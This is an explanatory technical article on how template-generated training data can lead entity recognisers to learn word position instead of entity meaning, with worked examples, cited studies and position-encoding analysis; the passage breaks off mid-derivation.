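# Shortcut learning from template-made training data: why an entity recogniser can learn word position instead of entity meaning

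## Entity recognition and training data made from templates

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of marking the words in a text that name a person, organisation, place or other listed type. Search engines, redaction tools and programs that build databases from documents rely on it. A recogniser learns the task from example sentences in which the names are already labelled. Labelling sentences by hand is slow, so developers often write a few sentence patterns with gaps and use a program to fill the gaps with names. This produces thousands of correctly labelled sentences in seconds, but the sentences can share a regularity that nobody intended. If every pattern opens with a person's name, a model can find every person in the data by marking the first word, without learning anything about names.

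### What a recogniser does

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, define a named entity as, roughly, anything that a proper name can refer to. In practice, the term also covers dates and prices. The recogniser has to decide where each name begins and ends and which type it belongs to. The type can be hard to decide even when the boundaries are easy. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Washington" is a person in a sentence about someone born into slavery, a sports team in one about a four-game series, a city when Blair arrives there, and a government when it passes a seatbelt law.

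A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token then gets a tag, which is either an entity type such as PER, ORG or LOC, or O for no entity. To keep longer names together, most datasets put B- before the type on a name's first token and I- on the rest, so "Jane Villanueva" becomes B-PER, I-PER. The examples below use only one-word names, so they don't need the prefixes.

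The usual model is a pretrained encoder such as BERT with a small classifier on top. The encoder is a network that has already gone through training on large amounts of unlabelled text. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the tokens to either side of it. Call the vector for token i hᵢ. The classifier multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and converts the resulting scores into probabilities over the tags:

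pᵢ = softmax(W hᵢ)

The model outputs the tag with the highest probability. Training compares pᵢ with the correct tag and adjusts W, and usually the encoder too, to make the correct tag more probable. The vector can contain information about the word's meaning or its position, because training only requires that the information help make the correct tag more probable.

Developers score recognisers by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are right, and recall is the share of true entities that the model found. With TP for correct predictions, FP for false ones and FN for entities missed:

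- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under exact matching, a prediction counts as correct only if both its boundaries and its type are right. A model that marks only "Jane" where the text has "Jane Villanueva" has made a false prediction and missed an entity.

To learn entity meaning, a model must learn both the word itself and the role it plays in its sentence. "Maria" is probably a person wherever it appears, while the meaning of "Washington" depends on its surroundings. The balance between word and context differs by entity type, as shown by tests of a personal-data detector on short synthetic English inputs in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026). The detector found 88.5% of people's names when the input contained only the name, and 99.4% when a phrase announcing the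 name came directly before it. For phone numbers, the figures were 31.8% and 91.9%, since a bare string of digits could be almost anything. Phrases placed after the value helped less (95.5% for names and 57.4% for phone numbers). In the card's sample sentences, however, moving the phrase also moves the value from the end of the sentence to the start, so the comparison does not separate the effect of context from the effect of position.

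### How templates produce labelled sentences

A template is a sentence with fixed words and one or more slots. These four will serve as the running example:

- {PER} works at {ORG} .
- {PER} lives in {LOC} .
- {PER} flew to {LOC} .
- {PER} joined {ORG} last year .

The name that goes into a slot is its filler. The developer also needs a list of fillers for each type: first names, companies, cities. The program picks a template, draws a filler for each slot and builds the sentence from left to right. Whenever it inserts a filler, it records the type and the character offsets, which are the filler's start and end positions in the finished string. If the third template is filled with "Maria" and "Oslo", "Maria" runs from character 0 to 5. The fixed words "flew to", with the spaces around them, take up the next nine characters, so "Oslo" runs from 14 to 18. A second routine then gives every token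 inside a recorded stretch the tag of that slot, and every other token the tag O.

No one has to label the sentences by hand, because the program records what it inserts and where. The labels are also exact, which hand labels often are not. With 50 people, 20 organisations and 30 places, the four templates yield 5,000 different sentences, which all share nine fixed words and a full stop.

The data generator in Presidio, an open-source toolkit for detecting personal data, fills templates such as "My name is {{name}}" with values drawn mostly from Faker, a library of fake values, and returns each sentence with its offsets. Faker draws every value independently, which can give a man called Mike an email address in somebody else's name, so Presidio's developers added a component that takes related values from a single record where possible. The tool can also convert an existing labelled dataset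 into templates by replacing each name with a slot, and then refill them. These templates have the variety of real sentences, which four handwritten templates lack.

A language model can write the templates too. In *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, Brundage (2026) wanted training data for a recogniser that removes owners' and vets' names from clinical notes. Brundage masked the identifiers in real notes and had a language model compose new notes that used only approved placeholders. Brundage then filled the placeholders locally in one left-to-right pass, recording offsets at each insertion. A fixed table mapped every placeholder to a tag, with vets, owners and patients tagged PER and clinics and laboratories tagged ORG.

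The labels were exact by construction, but the notes still differed from real ones. Among notes with any identifier, every synthetic note contained a person, compared with 76% of the real training notes. No synthetic note mentioned the same entity twice, while 15.5% of the real ones did. The synthetic notes were also shorter, with a median of 36 words compared with 57, although the prompt specified matching lengths. When Brundage replaced real notes with synthetic ones and kept the total constant, the share of documents with at least one missed identifier rose steadily. Adding synthetic notes to the real ones, with more training overall, lowered that share from 6.3% to 4.0% for the encoder PetBERT. When the amount of training was equal, a moderate share of synthetic notes did about as well as repeating the real notes, so most of the gain seems to have come from longer training. The synthetic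 notes could not replace real text, even though their wording was far more varied than that of the four templates above.

### Why developers generate data, and why they still train small recognisers

Privacy is the most obvious motive for using synthetic training data. A recogniser for personal data needs examples of such data, which are risky to collect and which organisations can rarely share. In *GLiNER2-PII*, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) give this reason for training a 0.3-billion-parameter model on 4,910 synthetic texts covering 42 entity types. Their generator worked from constraints on language, domain and format, which is a looser method than filling fixed templates.

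Templates also reduce checking work, because a person who checks one template has in effect checked every sentence made from it. In *When Speed Meets Intelligence*, Ghonim, Roberto and Bernardi (2026) at Amazon had annotators validate 409 English patterns such as "Play <Artist>". Filling these from catalogues gave 4,082 test utterances, about ten per pattern. Templates also help with rare entity types. Ordinary text may contain hardly any examples of a particular account-number format, but a generator can produce as many as the developer wants. For a similar purpose, de Bourcy and colleagues varied the formats of known values and inserted the results into natural contexts when building Privacy Filter's training data.

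A large language model can list the names in a text on request, and accuracy alone would not justify training a dedicated recogniser in 2026. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) compared both kinds of model on the same desktop-class hardware, without training either further. On clean news text, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter language model, scored an F1 of 0.753 against 0.739 for GLiNER-large, an encoder about a ninth of its size, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The encoder scored higher on noisy social-media text (0.599 to 0.506), and the language model scored higher on long articles (0.684 to 0.603).

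The practical differences were larger, but not in every case. GLiNER-large took 4.0 seconds per long article, not much less than the language model's 5.1. GLiNER-small took under one second and needed 0.7 GB of memory instead of 4.3, but was somewhat less accurate. Shrinking the language model was a poor alternative, because the version with 0.6 billion parameters failed to complete a valid answer on 27% of the long articles, which never happened with the encoders.

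The gap in size and speed widens against bigger language models. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2026) presents OTTER, an encoder built for more than 100 languages. OTTER came within 1.4 F1 points of Qwen3-32B and 5.4 points of Gemma3-27B, and was roughly 90 times smaller and ten to a hundred times faster. The clearest figure on cost comes from the related task of text classification. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders cost about two orders of magnitude less than prompted language models, with equal or better accuracy. For personal data, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a compact detector that outperforms larger baselines at much lower cost.

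Ghonim and colleagues describe an example from a voice assistant, which has to answer at once and whose catalogues gain new songs and products every day. They judged large language models too slow and too expensive to run on each request, so they used one to label real user traffic and trained a smaller encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, on those labels. Adding 3,724 English utterances labelled in this way raised the smaller model's F1 on English conversational requests by 13.84% relative to the same model without them. In this experiment, they used the template-made utterances only as test data, so the gain does not measure the effect of training on templates.

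Small recognisers also adapt fast. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active for any one token, and it runs on a laptop. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on synthetic legal and medical questions, using an unusual labelling policy that counts only details about the person asking as personal data. Its token-level F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962 after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples. Such fast adaptation is useful when the developer wants the model to learn a dataset's conventions, but less so when the developer has not noticed some of them.

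### When the first word is always a person

Suppose a recogniser trained on the 5,000 sentences from the running example has learned the rule that the first word is a person. It then receives the sentence "Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo."

| | Yesterday | Maria | flew | to | Oslo | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | O | PER | O | O | LOC | O |
| Model that learned position | PER | O | O | O | LOC | O |

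The model marks "Yesterday" as a person and misses Maria. Assuming, as in the table, that it still recognises Oslo (perhaps from the word "to" in front of it), it makes one correct prediction and one false one, and misses one entity. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.5. For persons alone, all three are zero. This example is invented, but the pattern has been known in machine learning for years as shortcut learning.

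Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Their demonstration also involves position, though in images. They trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to chance. It had learned to use location instead of shape, and nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended cue.

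Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a wider classification of decision rules, which applies fairly well to the templates. Some rules fail even on the training data, as "every capitalised word is a person" does when it mislabels Oslo. Others fit the training data but fail on fresh sentences of the same kind, as when a model memorises each training sentence with its tags. This is overfitting, and an ordinary test set catches it. The shortcut "the first word is a person" passes that test because fresh sentences from the same templates also begin with a person. It fails only on sentences that don't follow the templates. The intended rule, which uses the word and its role, works on both kinds of sentence.

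The distinction depends on how the test data relate to the training data. Machine-learning researchers call test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they are sampled from the same source in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) when they differ systematically from the training data. A developer who generates 5,000 sentences and sets aside 1,000 at random for testing has an i.i.d. test. Each of those 1,000 sentences begins with a person's name and contains no other person's name, so the first-word rule gets a perfect F1 score on persons, and a model that had learned what names are could not score higher.

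## Why the position of a word predicts its label in template data

The first-word rule scores perfectly on the running example because a token's place in the sentence settles whether it is a person. One sentence from each template is enough to work this out. The columns give each token's position:

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {PER} works at {ORG} . | PER | O | O | ORG | O | |
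| {PER} lives in {LOC} . | PER | O | O | LOC | O | |
| {PER} flew to {LOC} . | PER | O | O | LOC | O | |
| {PER} joined {ORG} last year . | PER | O | ORG | O | O | O |

Counting full stops, there are 21 tokens: four PER, two ORG, two LOC and 13 O. A token picked at random is a person with probability 4/21, or about 0.19. Its position changes this completely:

- P(PER | first) = 4/4 = 1
- P(PER | not first) = 0/17 = 0

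Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For someone who knows nothing about a token, the uncertainty over whether it is PER is

H = −(4/21) log₂(4/21) − (17/21) log₂(17/21) ≈ 0.70 bits

Knowing whether the token comes first removes all uncertainty about its label, so position carries all 0.70 bits. In the full set of 5,000 sentences the figure is 0.71, because there are more places than organisations and the templates with a place slot produce more sentences. The two conditional probabilities stay at 1 and 0.

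Position predicts the other tags less reliably. The fourth position, for instance, can hold an organisation, a place or the word "last". The uncertainty over all four tags is 1.53 bits, and knowing a word's exact position removes about 1.09 bits.

Where position alone doesn't determine the label, the fixed words do. The word after "at" or "joined" is always an organisation, the word after "in" or "to" is always a place, and organisations and places appear nowhere else. A model can therefore tag all 21 tokens correctly by looking only at the token to the left: PER if there is none, ORG after "at" or "joined", LOC after "in" or "to", and O otherwise. A model using this rule ignores the word it is tagging, so in "Banana works at seven" it would tag "Banana" as a person and "seven" as an organisation.

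### More names, the same four structures

Doubling the list of people from 50 to 100 increases the number of sentences from 5,000 to 10,000. But the four templates still produce only four sentence structures, and all four begin with a person's name.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple model of why more data of the same kind does not help. Someone draws examples from an unbiased source and, with probability r, throws out any example in which a certain feature appears without a certain label. If there are two equally common labels, the feature then comes with that label with probability 1/(2 − r). The number of examples does not appear in this formula. Collecting more of them only brings the measured proportion closer to the biased value. The author of the four templates has in effect set r to 1 for the feature "first in the sentence", by never writing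 a sentence that opens with anything but a person. The formula then gives 1. (Tags are not equally common in the running example, but with r = 1 the answer is the same for any mix.)

Longer lists of fillers also weaken the evidence for each individual name. Gardner and colleagues propose a test of whether a feature and a label occur together more often than chance would explain. If p̂ is the observed proportion, p₀ the proportion expected by chance and n the number of times the feature occurs,

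z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

In the template data, p̂ is 1 for "first in the sentence" and also for "is the word Maria". With p₀ = 0.5, z is simply the square root of n. If the dataset stays at 5,000 sentences while the list of people grows, the values are:

| People in the list | Sentences per name | z for one name | z for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 10.0 | 70.7 |
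| 500 | 10 | 3.2 | 70.7 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 70.7 |

Using the true share of persons, 4/21, as the baseline would roughly double every value without changing the comparison. The calculation also assumes 5,000 independent observations, but the word order in these sentences reflects four decisions by one developer, and with n = 4, z is only 2. In addition, a pretrained encoder already gives "Maria" and "Ahmed" similar vectors, so sentences with one name provide some evidence about the other. That evidence depends on what the names have in common, though, while every sentence supports the position cue in the same way.

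Some people do consider using a list with a single filler, as in the first row of the table. In *How important is the actual labeled word in NER?*, a thread on the support forum of the annotation tool Prodigy, a newcomer suggested writing "PERSON" wherever a synthetic sentence needed a name. Ines replied that such data would give "amazing results" but a model "likely pretty useless in practice". Ines explained that the recogniser in spaCy, a language-processing library, uses the token's normalised text, its first and last characters, its pattern of capitals and, where available, its word vector. With only one filler, the model can learn to look for the string "PERSON", which real texts do not use in place of names. Using varied, real names removes that shortcut, but the model can still use a word's position to predict its label.

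They may even push a model towards it. In 2020, Lin, Lu and colleagues, in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned a BERT tagger on altered versions of ACE2005, a corpus of natural text. In one version they replaced each name with a random string of words, reusing the string whenever the name recurred. In another, they gave every mention a new string. Neither kind of string looked like a name, but the model could memorise the repeated ones. On mentions that the training data did not cover, the model trained on repeated strings reached a precision of 38.3% and a recall of 46.7%, compared with 49.4% and 54.0% for the model trained on new strings.

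Lin and colleagues conclude that repeated names encourage memorising and that a model trained without them learns more from context. Removing repeated names is an improvement in ACE2005 because the contexts are real and varied. In the running example, the context is a position and nine fixed words, so removing repeated names could well strengthen the shortcut. This is an inference, since they did not test templates.

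They did try something close to templates, however. They kept a fraction of the training sentences, duplicated them and refilled them with names of the same type from the full training set. For people, organisations and geopolitical entities such as countries, scores stopped improving significantly once they kept more than about 30% of the sentences. This is encouraging for developers who make templates from real sentences. But the full training set has 18,739 mentions, so 30% of it still offers thousands of different slots, compared with eight in the running example.

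A more recent experiment varied how names and templates combine, though the task was to recall facts rather than tag entities. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 50 abstract tokens. Each sequence came from one of ten templates with two slots, which held a linked pair of tokens (the "fact"). The model saw the first half of a sequence, which contained the first token of the pair, and had to complete the rest with the second token in its slot. The researchers varied the number of templates in which each fact appeared, while keeping every fact and every template about equally frequent in training. They then tested the model on facts in templates where it had not yet seen them.

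When the slots moved from template to template, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates made severe errors on the new combinations. When all ten templates had their slots in the same two places, seeing each fact in so few templates delayed learning only slightly, because the fixed position acted as a strong cue. Fixed slots helped in this test because the test sequences had them too. The experiment did not test slots in positions they never had in training, which is the case that matters for the first-word rule. The running example gets the highest possible score on Behnia and colleagues' measure of diversity because every person appears in all four templates, even though every person appears only in first position.

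### Three rules that make no training errors

At least three rules for finding people fit all 5,000 sentences:

- **Position rule:** the first token is a person.
- **Fixed-word rule:** the token before "works", "lives", "flew" or "joined" is a person.
- **Name rule:** a token that is a person's name is a person.

They mark exactly the same tokens in the training data, and differ only on sentences that the templates cannot produce:

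| Sentence | Position rule | Fixed-word rule | Name rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo. | Yesterday | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Lufthansa flew to Oslo. | Lufthansa | Lufthansa | nobody | nobody |
| The award went to Maria. | The | nobody | Maria | Maria |
| Washington passed a seatbelt law. | Washington | nobody | Washington | nobody |

The name rule does best, but it fails on "Washington". The intended rule, which also considers the word's role, makes no training errors either.

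The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a setting underspecified when several features each allow 100% accuracy on the training set. The training set then does not determine which feature a model should follow on new data where they disagree, so choosing correctly takes additional information about the task. A single training sentence with a person in second position would supply some of that information, because the position rule would mislabel the person.

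Fresh test sentences from the same source do not show whether a recogniser has learned position or meaning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similarly low error on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the intended rule cannot score as well as the shortcut. One of their examples of such a conflict is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information that the photograph does not contain, so a model that ignores them could lose accuracy on the test set. In the running example, a recogniser could ignore position without losing any F1, because the other rules also score perfectly.

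Overlap between the lists of fillers can change this. If "Jordan" is on both the list of people and the list of places, the generator can produce "Jordan lives in Jordan." A rule that considers only the word must give both tokens the same tag, so it gets one wrong. The position rule still finds every person, and the intended rule still fits the data because it considers the word's role. The overlap therefore penalises a model for relying on names alone, but nothing penalises it for relying on position.

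Underspecification also makes results unpredictable. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for images, medical records and language, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. Models with equal held-out scores behaved differently on tests of specific weaknesses. Two recognisers trained on the same 5,000 sentences could likewise score the same but label "Yesterday" differently. Behnia and colleagues found that, for their small transformers, solutions that generalise were among those with the lowest possible training loss at every level of diversity, but training often failed to reach them when diversity was low. Since all the rules fit the labels, the rule a model learns depends on how it learns.

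### Which correlations count as spurious

In the training data, the position rule and the name rule both predict the label perfectly. It is obvious to a person that the position rule is a mistake and the name rule is mostly right, but researchers disagree about what makes one of these correlations spurious.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that no single feature in a language-understanding task should be informative by itself. Formally, p(y | xᵢ), the probability of each label y given a feature xᵢ, should be uniform. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate review scores can benefit from the correlation, but they object to data that let a model succeed without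 understanding how words combine.

They mostly treat individual words as the features, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Position can equally be treated as a feature, since BERT adds a position embedding to each word's vector before the first layer. By their standard, the probability of PER in first position should be 0.5, but it is 1, the largest possible deviation. "Maria" and "flew" fail the standard just as badly, because "Maria" is always PER and "flew" is always O. Even in an ideal corpus, "Maria" would usually be a person and "the" would nearly always be O. The standard is useful for finding strong cues in a dataset, but for NER it does not separate the cue the developer wants to remove from the knowledge the recogniser needs.

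Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar for reviews. Each sentence has a subject, a linking phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this preference. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is then (1 + α)/2. Unless α is zero, the word "pizza" helps predict the sentiment, yet replacing it with "movie" would not change any sentence's sentiment. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to that word.

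Conversely, if plain and negated phrases are equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one can reverse it. All three parts of the sentence become uninformative only if α is zero and negation is exactly balanced, and a larger grammar would need more such coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every feature correlates with the label in realistic data, so finding the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the domain. The features to remove are those that predict the label even though changing them does not change the label.

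The first position fits that description. Adding "Yesterday" before "Maria flew to Oslo" moves Maria from first to second position, but she is still a person. Replacing "Maria" with "Lufthansa" changes the tag but not the position. The tag depends on the word, not on its position, yet in the four templates position predicts the tag as strongly as pizza predicts praise when α = 1. Judging that the tag doesn't depend on position requires knowing that adding an adverb does not change who is a person. Nobody could learn that from the 5,000 sentences, because none starts with an adverb.

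Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, refine the distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when the feature changes. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both because it is irrelevant to the sentiment. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, and even a human reader has to use it. This answers Gardner and colleagues, since depending on "not" is a fault only when the model ignores everything around it.

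Being the first word is irrelevant in this sense. Moving "Maria" elsewhere in the sentence does not change its label, and moving "the" to the front does not make it a person's name. The surrounding words are often necessary, as with "Washington", so a recogniser should ignore absolute position but still use context. The distinction also affects which remedies can work, and position appears to be the easier kind of problem to fix. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments on text classification, mainly with the encoder RoBERTa-large, balancing the data was effective for irrelevant features. It did not even out performance for necessary features, and removing those from the model's internal vectors significantly reduced accuracy.

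Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can remove every spurious correlation. Their toy training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, as Gardner and colleagues require, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that models need default assumptions when the context gives little help. "Maria is a person" is a sensible default, but "the first word is a person" could be one only if real texts tended to open with people.

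### Position in ordinary text

In *Technical Report*, Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023) found that some entity types have skewed positions in two standard benchmarks. In the training set of CoNLL-2003, which consists of Reuters news, more than half of the person (PER) mentions fall within the first five words. PER and MISC, the tag for miscellaneous names, both cluster in the first ten. In OntoNotes 5.0, a larger corpus with more entity types, mentions of events, works of art and laws are spread over the first 40 words, but mentions of people again have a skewed distribution.

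Word position predicts the label partly because sentences are short. Ben Amor and colleagues found that 80% of the sequences in CoNLL-2003 and 74% of those in OntoNotes have 25 words or fewer. The average sentence in the CoNLL-2003 test set has 12.67 tokens, according to Liu and Ritter's *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022). A name placed at random in a sentence of that length would fall in the first five words about 39% of the time, and more often in a shorter sentence.

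The sentences are short partly because many of them are lines from sports results, such as "1. Jesper Ronnback ( Sweden ) 25.76 points", as Liu and Ritter point out. Without such tables the average length rises to 18.50 tokens, and in comparable Reuters articles from 2020 it is 23.64. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, classified all 231 test documents and found that 101 were about sports and that 73 contained only tabular data below the headline. A results table is much like a template, with a rank, a name, a country and a score in fixed order. Neither group measured how much of the position skew comes from these tables, but the tables probably contribute to it.

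In natural text, however, names are less tied to one position than in the running example. Nearly half of the names of people in CoNLL-2003 come after the fifth word, so a model that relied on position alone would make many training errors and have to learn something else. Liu and Ritter's results suggest that strong models do. They fine-tuned more than 20 models on CoNLL-2003 and tested them on the 2020 articles, whose sentences are almost twice as long. Relative to the original test set, the F1 of RoBERTa-large rose by 0.64%, while the F1 of a BiLSTM-CRF, an older recurrent network, fell by 20%. Their experiment was about the age of the training data, and names may appear early in the newer articles too, so it does not rule out some reliance on position. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists NER among the tasks where models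 favour the start of the input, and mentions training data and the truncation of long inputs as suspected causes.

A correlation can also be reliable in some settings when neither variable causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. Changing the tide would not change the light, since both follow the phase of the moon, but the relationship is stable enough to be useful. Word position could be equally useful to a recogniser that only processes race results, or forms that always begin with the customer's name. Relying on position causes errors once the recogniser has to process sentences that can begin with a word like "Yesterday" instead of a name.

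## Why training settles on position before names

A recogniser can learn the first-word rule only if its input marks the first word. Transformers mark it in several ways, and newer methods of encoding word order keep most of these. Training then tends to favour position, because every mention of a person in the template data supports the position rule, whereas a sentence about Maria gives direct evidence about only one name.

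### How a recogniser can tell which word comes first

The encoder in a modern recogniser is a transformer, which mixes information between tokens through attention. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Each token's new vector is a weighted sum of the values, with more weight on tokens whose keys better match its query. Word order plays no part in this calculation. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that scrambling the input of such a network scrambles its output in the same way. "Maria" would get the same vector in "Maria emailed Ahmed" as in "Ahmed emailed Maria", so the network needs separate information about position.

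BERT adds this information before the first layer. The input vector for the token in place i is a sum of three vectors:

xᵢ = T[wᵢ] + S[sᵢ] + P[i]

T[wᵢ] represents the token itself, S[sᵢ] indicates which of two input texts it belongs to, and P[i] is the position embedding. Recognisers usually process one text at a time, so S is the same for every token. The original transformer calculated its position vectors from sine and cosine functions, while later models such as GPT learned them in training (*Attention Needs to Focus*, 2026). BERT also learns its position vectors. It puts a special start marker in position 0, so the first word always gets P[1]. If each name is a single token, every person's input vector in the template data contains P[1] and no other token's does. A classifier can then find every person by detecting P[1], provided that the encoder's layers preserve it.

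Models with absolute position embeddings depend on them, sometimes heavily. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) added the same number to the position of every word in ordinary sentences, so that a sentence might occupy positions 102 to 110 instead of 2 to 10. The words, their order and the distances between them stayed the same, so a model that used only relative order would have processed the sentence as before.

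They first compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The shift sharply reduced the scores of BART, GPT-2 and OPT, but not of RoBERTa. For more than 70% of the sentences, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how improbable a model rates a text) was lowest when k was zero. They also tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six other language tasks, and the larger models were no more stable.

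Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to the template problem. They trained all four kinds of model on three sentence-level tasks with shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300, and tested each model at every shift. Scores fell whenever the test shift differed from the training shift, which they attribute to overfitting to specific positions. But these tasks required only one label per sentence, and the shifts were far larger than the one place that "Yesterday" moves "Maria". RoBERTa, the model most like a recogniser's encoder, was also the most robust in the grammar test. The drop in recognisers' F1 on entities in later positions, covered in the next section, is more direct evidence about NER.

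Even without position embeddings, the start marker and the neighbouring words would identify the first word. An attention head that attends to the token one place to the left gets the marker for the first word and another word for every later token. Sinha and colleagues initially shifted the marker along with the sentence, and the scores improved significantly when they left the marker in its usual place.

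Capital letters are another hint. In the four templates only names have capitals, since a name always opens the sentence and the fixed words come later. A case-sensitive model could learn that a capitalised word is a person unless it follows "at", "joined", "in" or "to". This rule finds Maria in "Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo", but also marks "Yesterday" as a person, though it is capitalised only because it opens the sentence.

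Recognisers that are not transformers can also use position. *NER Model Features* is a thread on Prodigy's support forum about an older version of spaCy. In it, a user described training documents that often began with the entity, although in real documents it could appear anywhere. The reply was that the model would "definitely pay attention to whether the word is the first one". The model's features also included up to four words on either side, parts of the word itself, the previously tagged entity and the entity currently open.

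Such a window gives the exact position of words near the start, because the first word has four empty places on its left, the second has three, and the fifth has none. These empty places mark only the start of a document. If a developer trains on single sentences and then processes whole documents, the cue occurs once per document. If the documents are first split into sentences, it occurs in every sentence. The documentation for spaCy's *EntityRecognizer* says the algorithm assumes that the most decisive information is close to an entity's first tokens, so a misleading cue at the start of a name may matter more than one in the middle.

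### Why relative and rotary encodings still reveal the first word

Many newer models encode the distance between two tokens instead of giving each place its own vector. Some add a penalty to the attention score that grows with distance. Rotary position embedding, which large language models have widely adopted, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. If R(m) is the rotation for place m, the match between a query q in place m and a key k in place n is

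⟨R(m)q, R(n)k⟩ = qᵀR(n − m)k

Only the difference n − m appears on the right-hand side, so moving both tokens ten places along does not change its value. But the start marker is always in place 0, so when the key belongs to the marker, n − m is −m, which gives the query token's absolute position.

Zivanovic, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025), in *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners*, proved this for their encoder and tested it on artificial inputs. They gave the network ten identical values, assigned each a random position between 0 and 50, and trained it to report the positions. With a learned start marker, the mean squared error was 0.062 for the smallest model and 0.0031 for the largest. Without the marker, it was 200.33 for every size, about the same as always answering 25. The experiment shows that a rotary encoder can recover position from a marker, but because the inputs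 contained no text, it does not show that an entity recogniser does so.

Absolute position also affects attention in language models. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied three families of left-to-right models with rotary position encoding. They predicted attention scores from the distance between tokens, with a separate value for each distance, and measured how much adding absolute position improved the prediction. For queries in the first five places, it explained an additional 0.25 to 0.31 of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. The figure fell to between 0.06 and 0.08 for the next seven places, and was below 0.02 after the first 25. Absolute position therefore has its largest effect at the start of the text, where the first-word rule applies.

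Much of the effect comes from the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. If all attention scores were equal, the first word after a start marker would give the marker half of its attention, the second word a third and the third word a quarter. These shares change fastest at the beginning of the text. The mask accounted for 49% to 80% of the effect in the first five positions. The rest came from position information in the tokens' own vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the start marker's embedding removed 40% of that remainder.

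BERT-style recognisers have no causal mask, so only part of this applies to them. Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from models trained with it, and left open whether the same division holds in models trained without one. They also didn't connect the signal to errors on any task. But when they moved the marker to place 8 in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral, the large share of attention it normally attracts moved with it, which supports the marker's role. In Qwen, which adds no marker, the first token of the input takes this role.

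### A classifier with one position feature and a thousand names

If a model can use both position and names, the relative frequency of the two kinds of evidence affects which it learns. A very simple classifier makes the effect easy to calculate. It decides only whether a token is a person, and has a feature for "first in the sentence" with weight w, a feature for each of N names with weight v, and a bias b, a constant that it adds to every score. It starts with all weights at zero and gives a token the probability

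p = σ(w × first + v × name + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

"First" is 1 for the first token and 0 elsewhere, and "name" is 1 if the token is on the list. Each name has its own weight v, but these weights remain equal if all names are equally frequent.

Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the error, summed over the tokens that have the feature. For a person, the error is 1 − p. With M person tokens in the data and a learning rate η, one pass changes the weights by

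- Δw = η M (1 − p)
- Δv = η (M/N) (1 − p)

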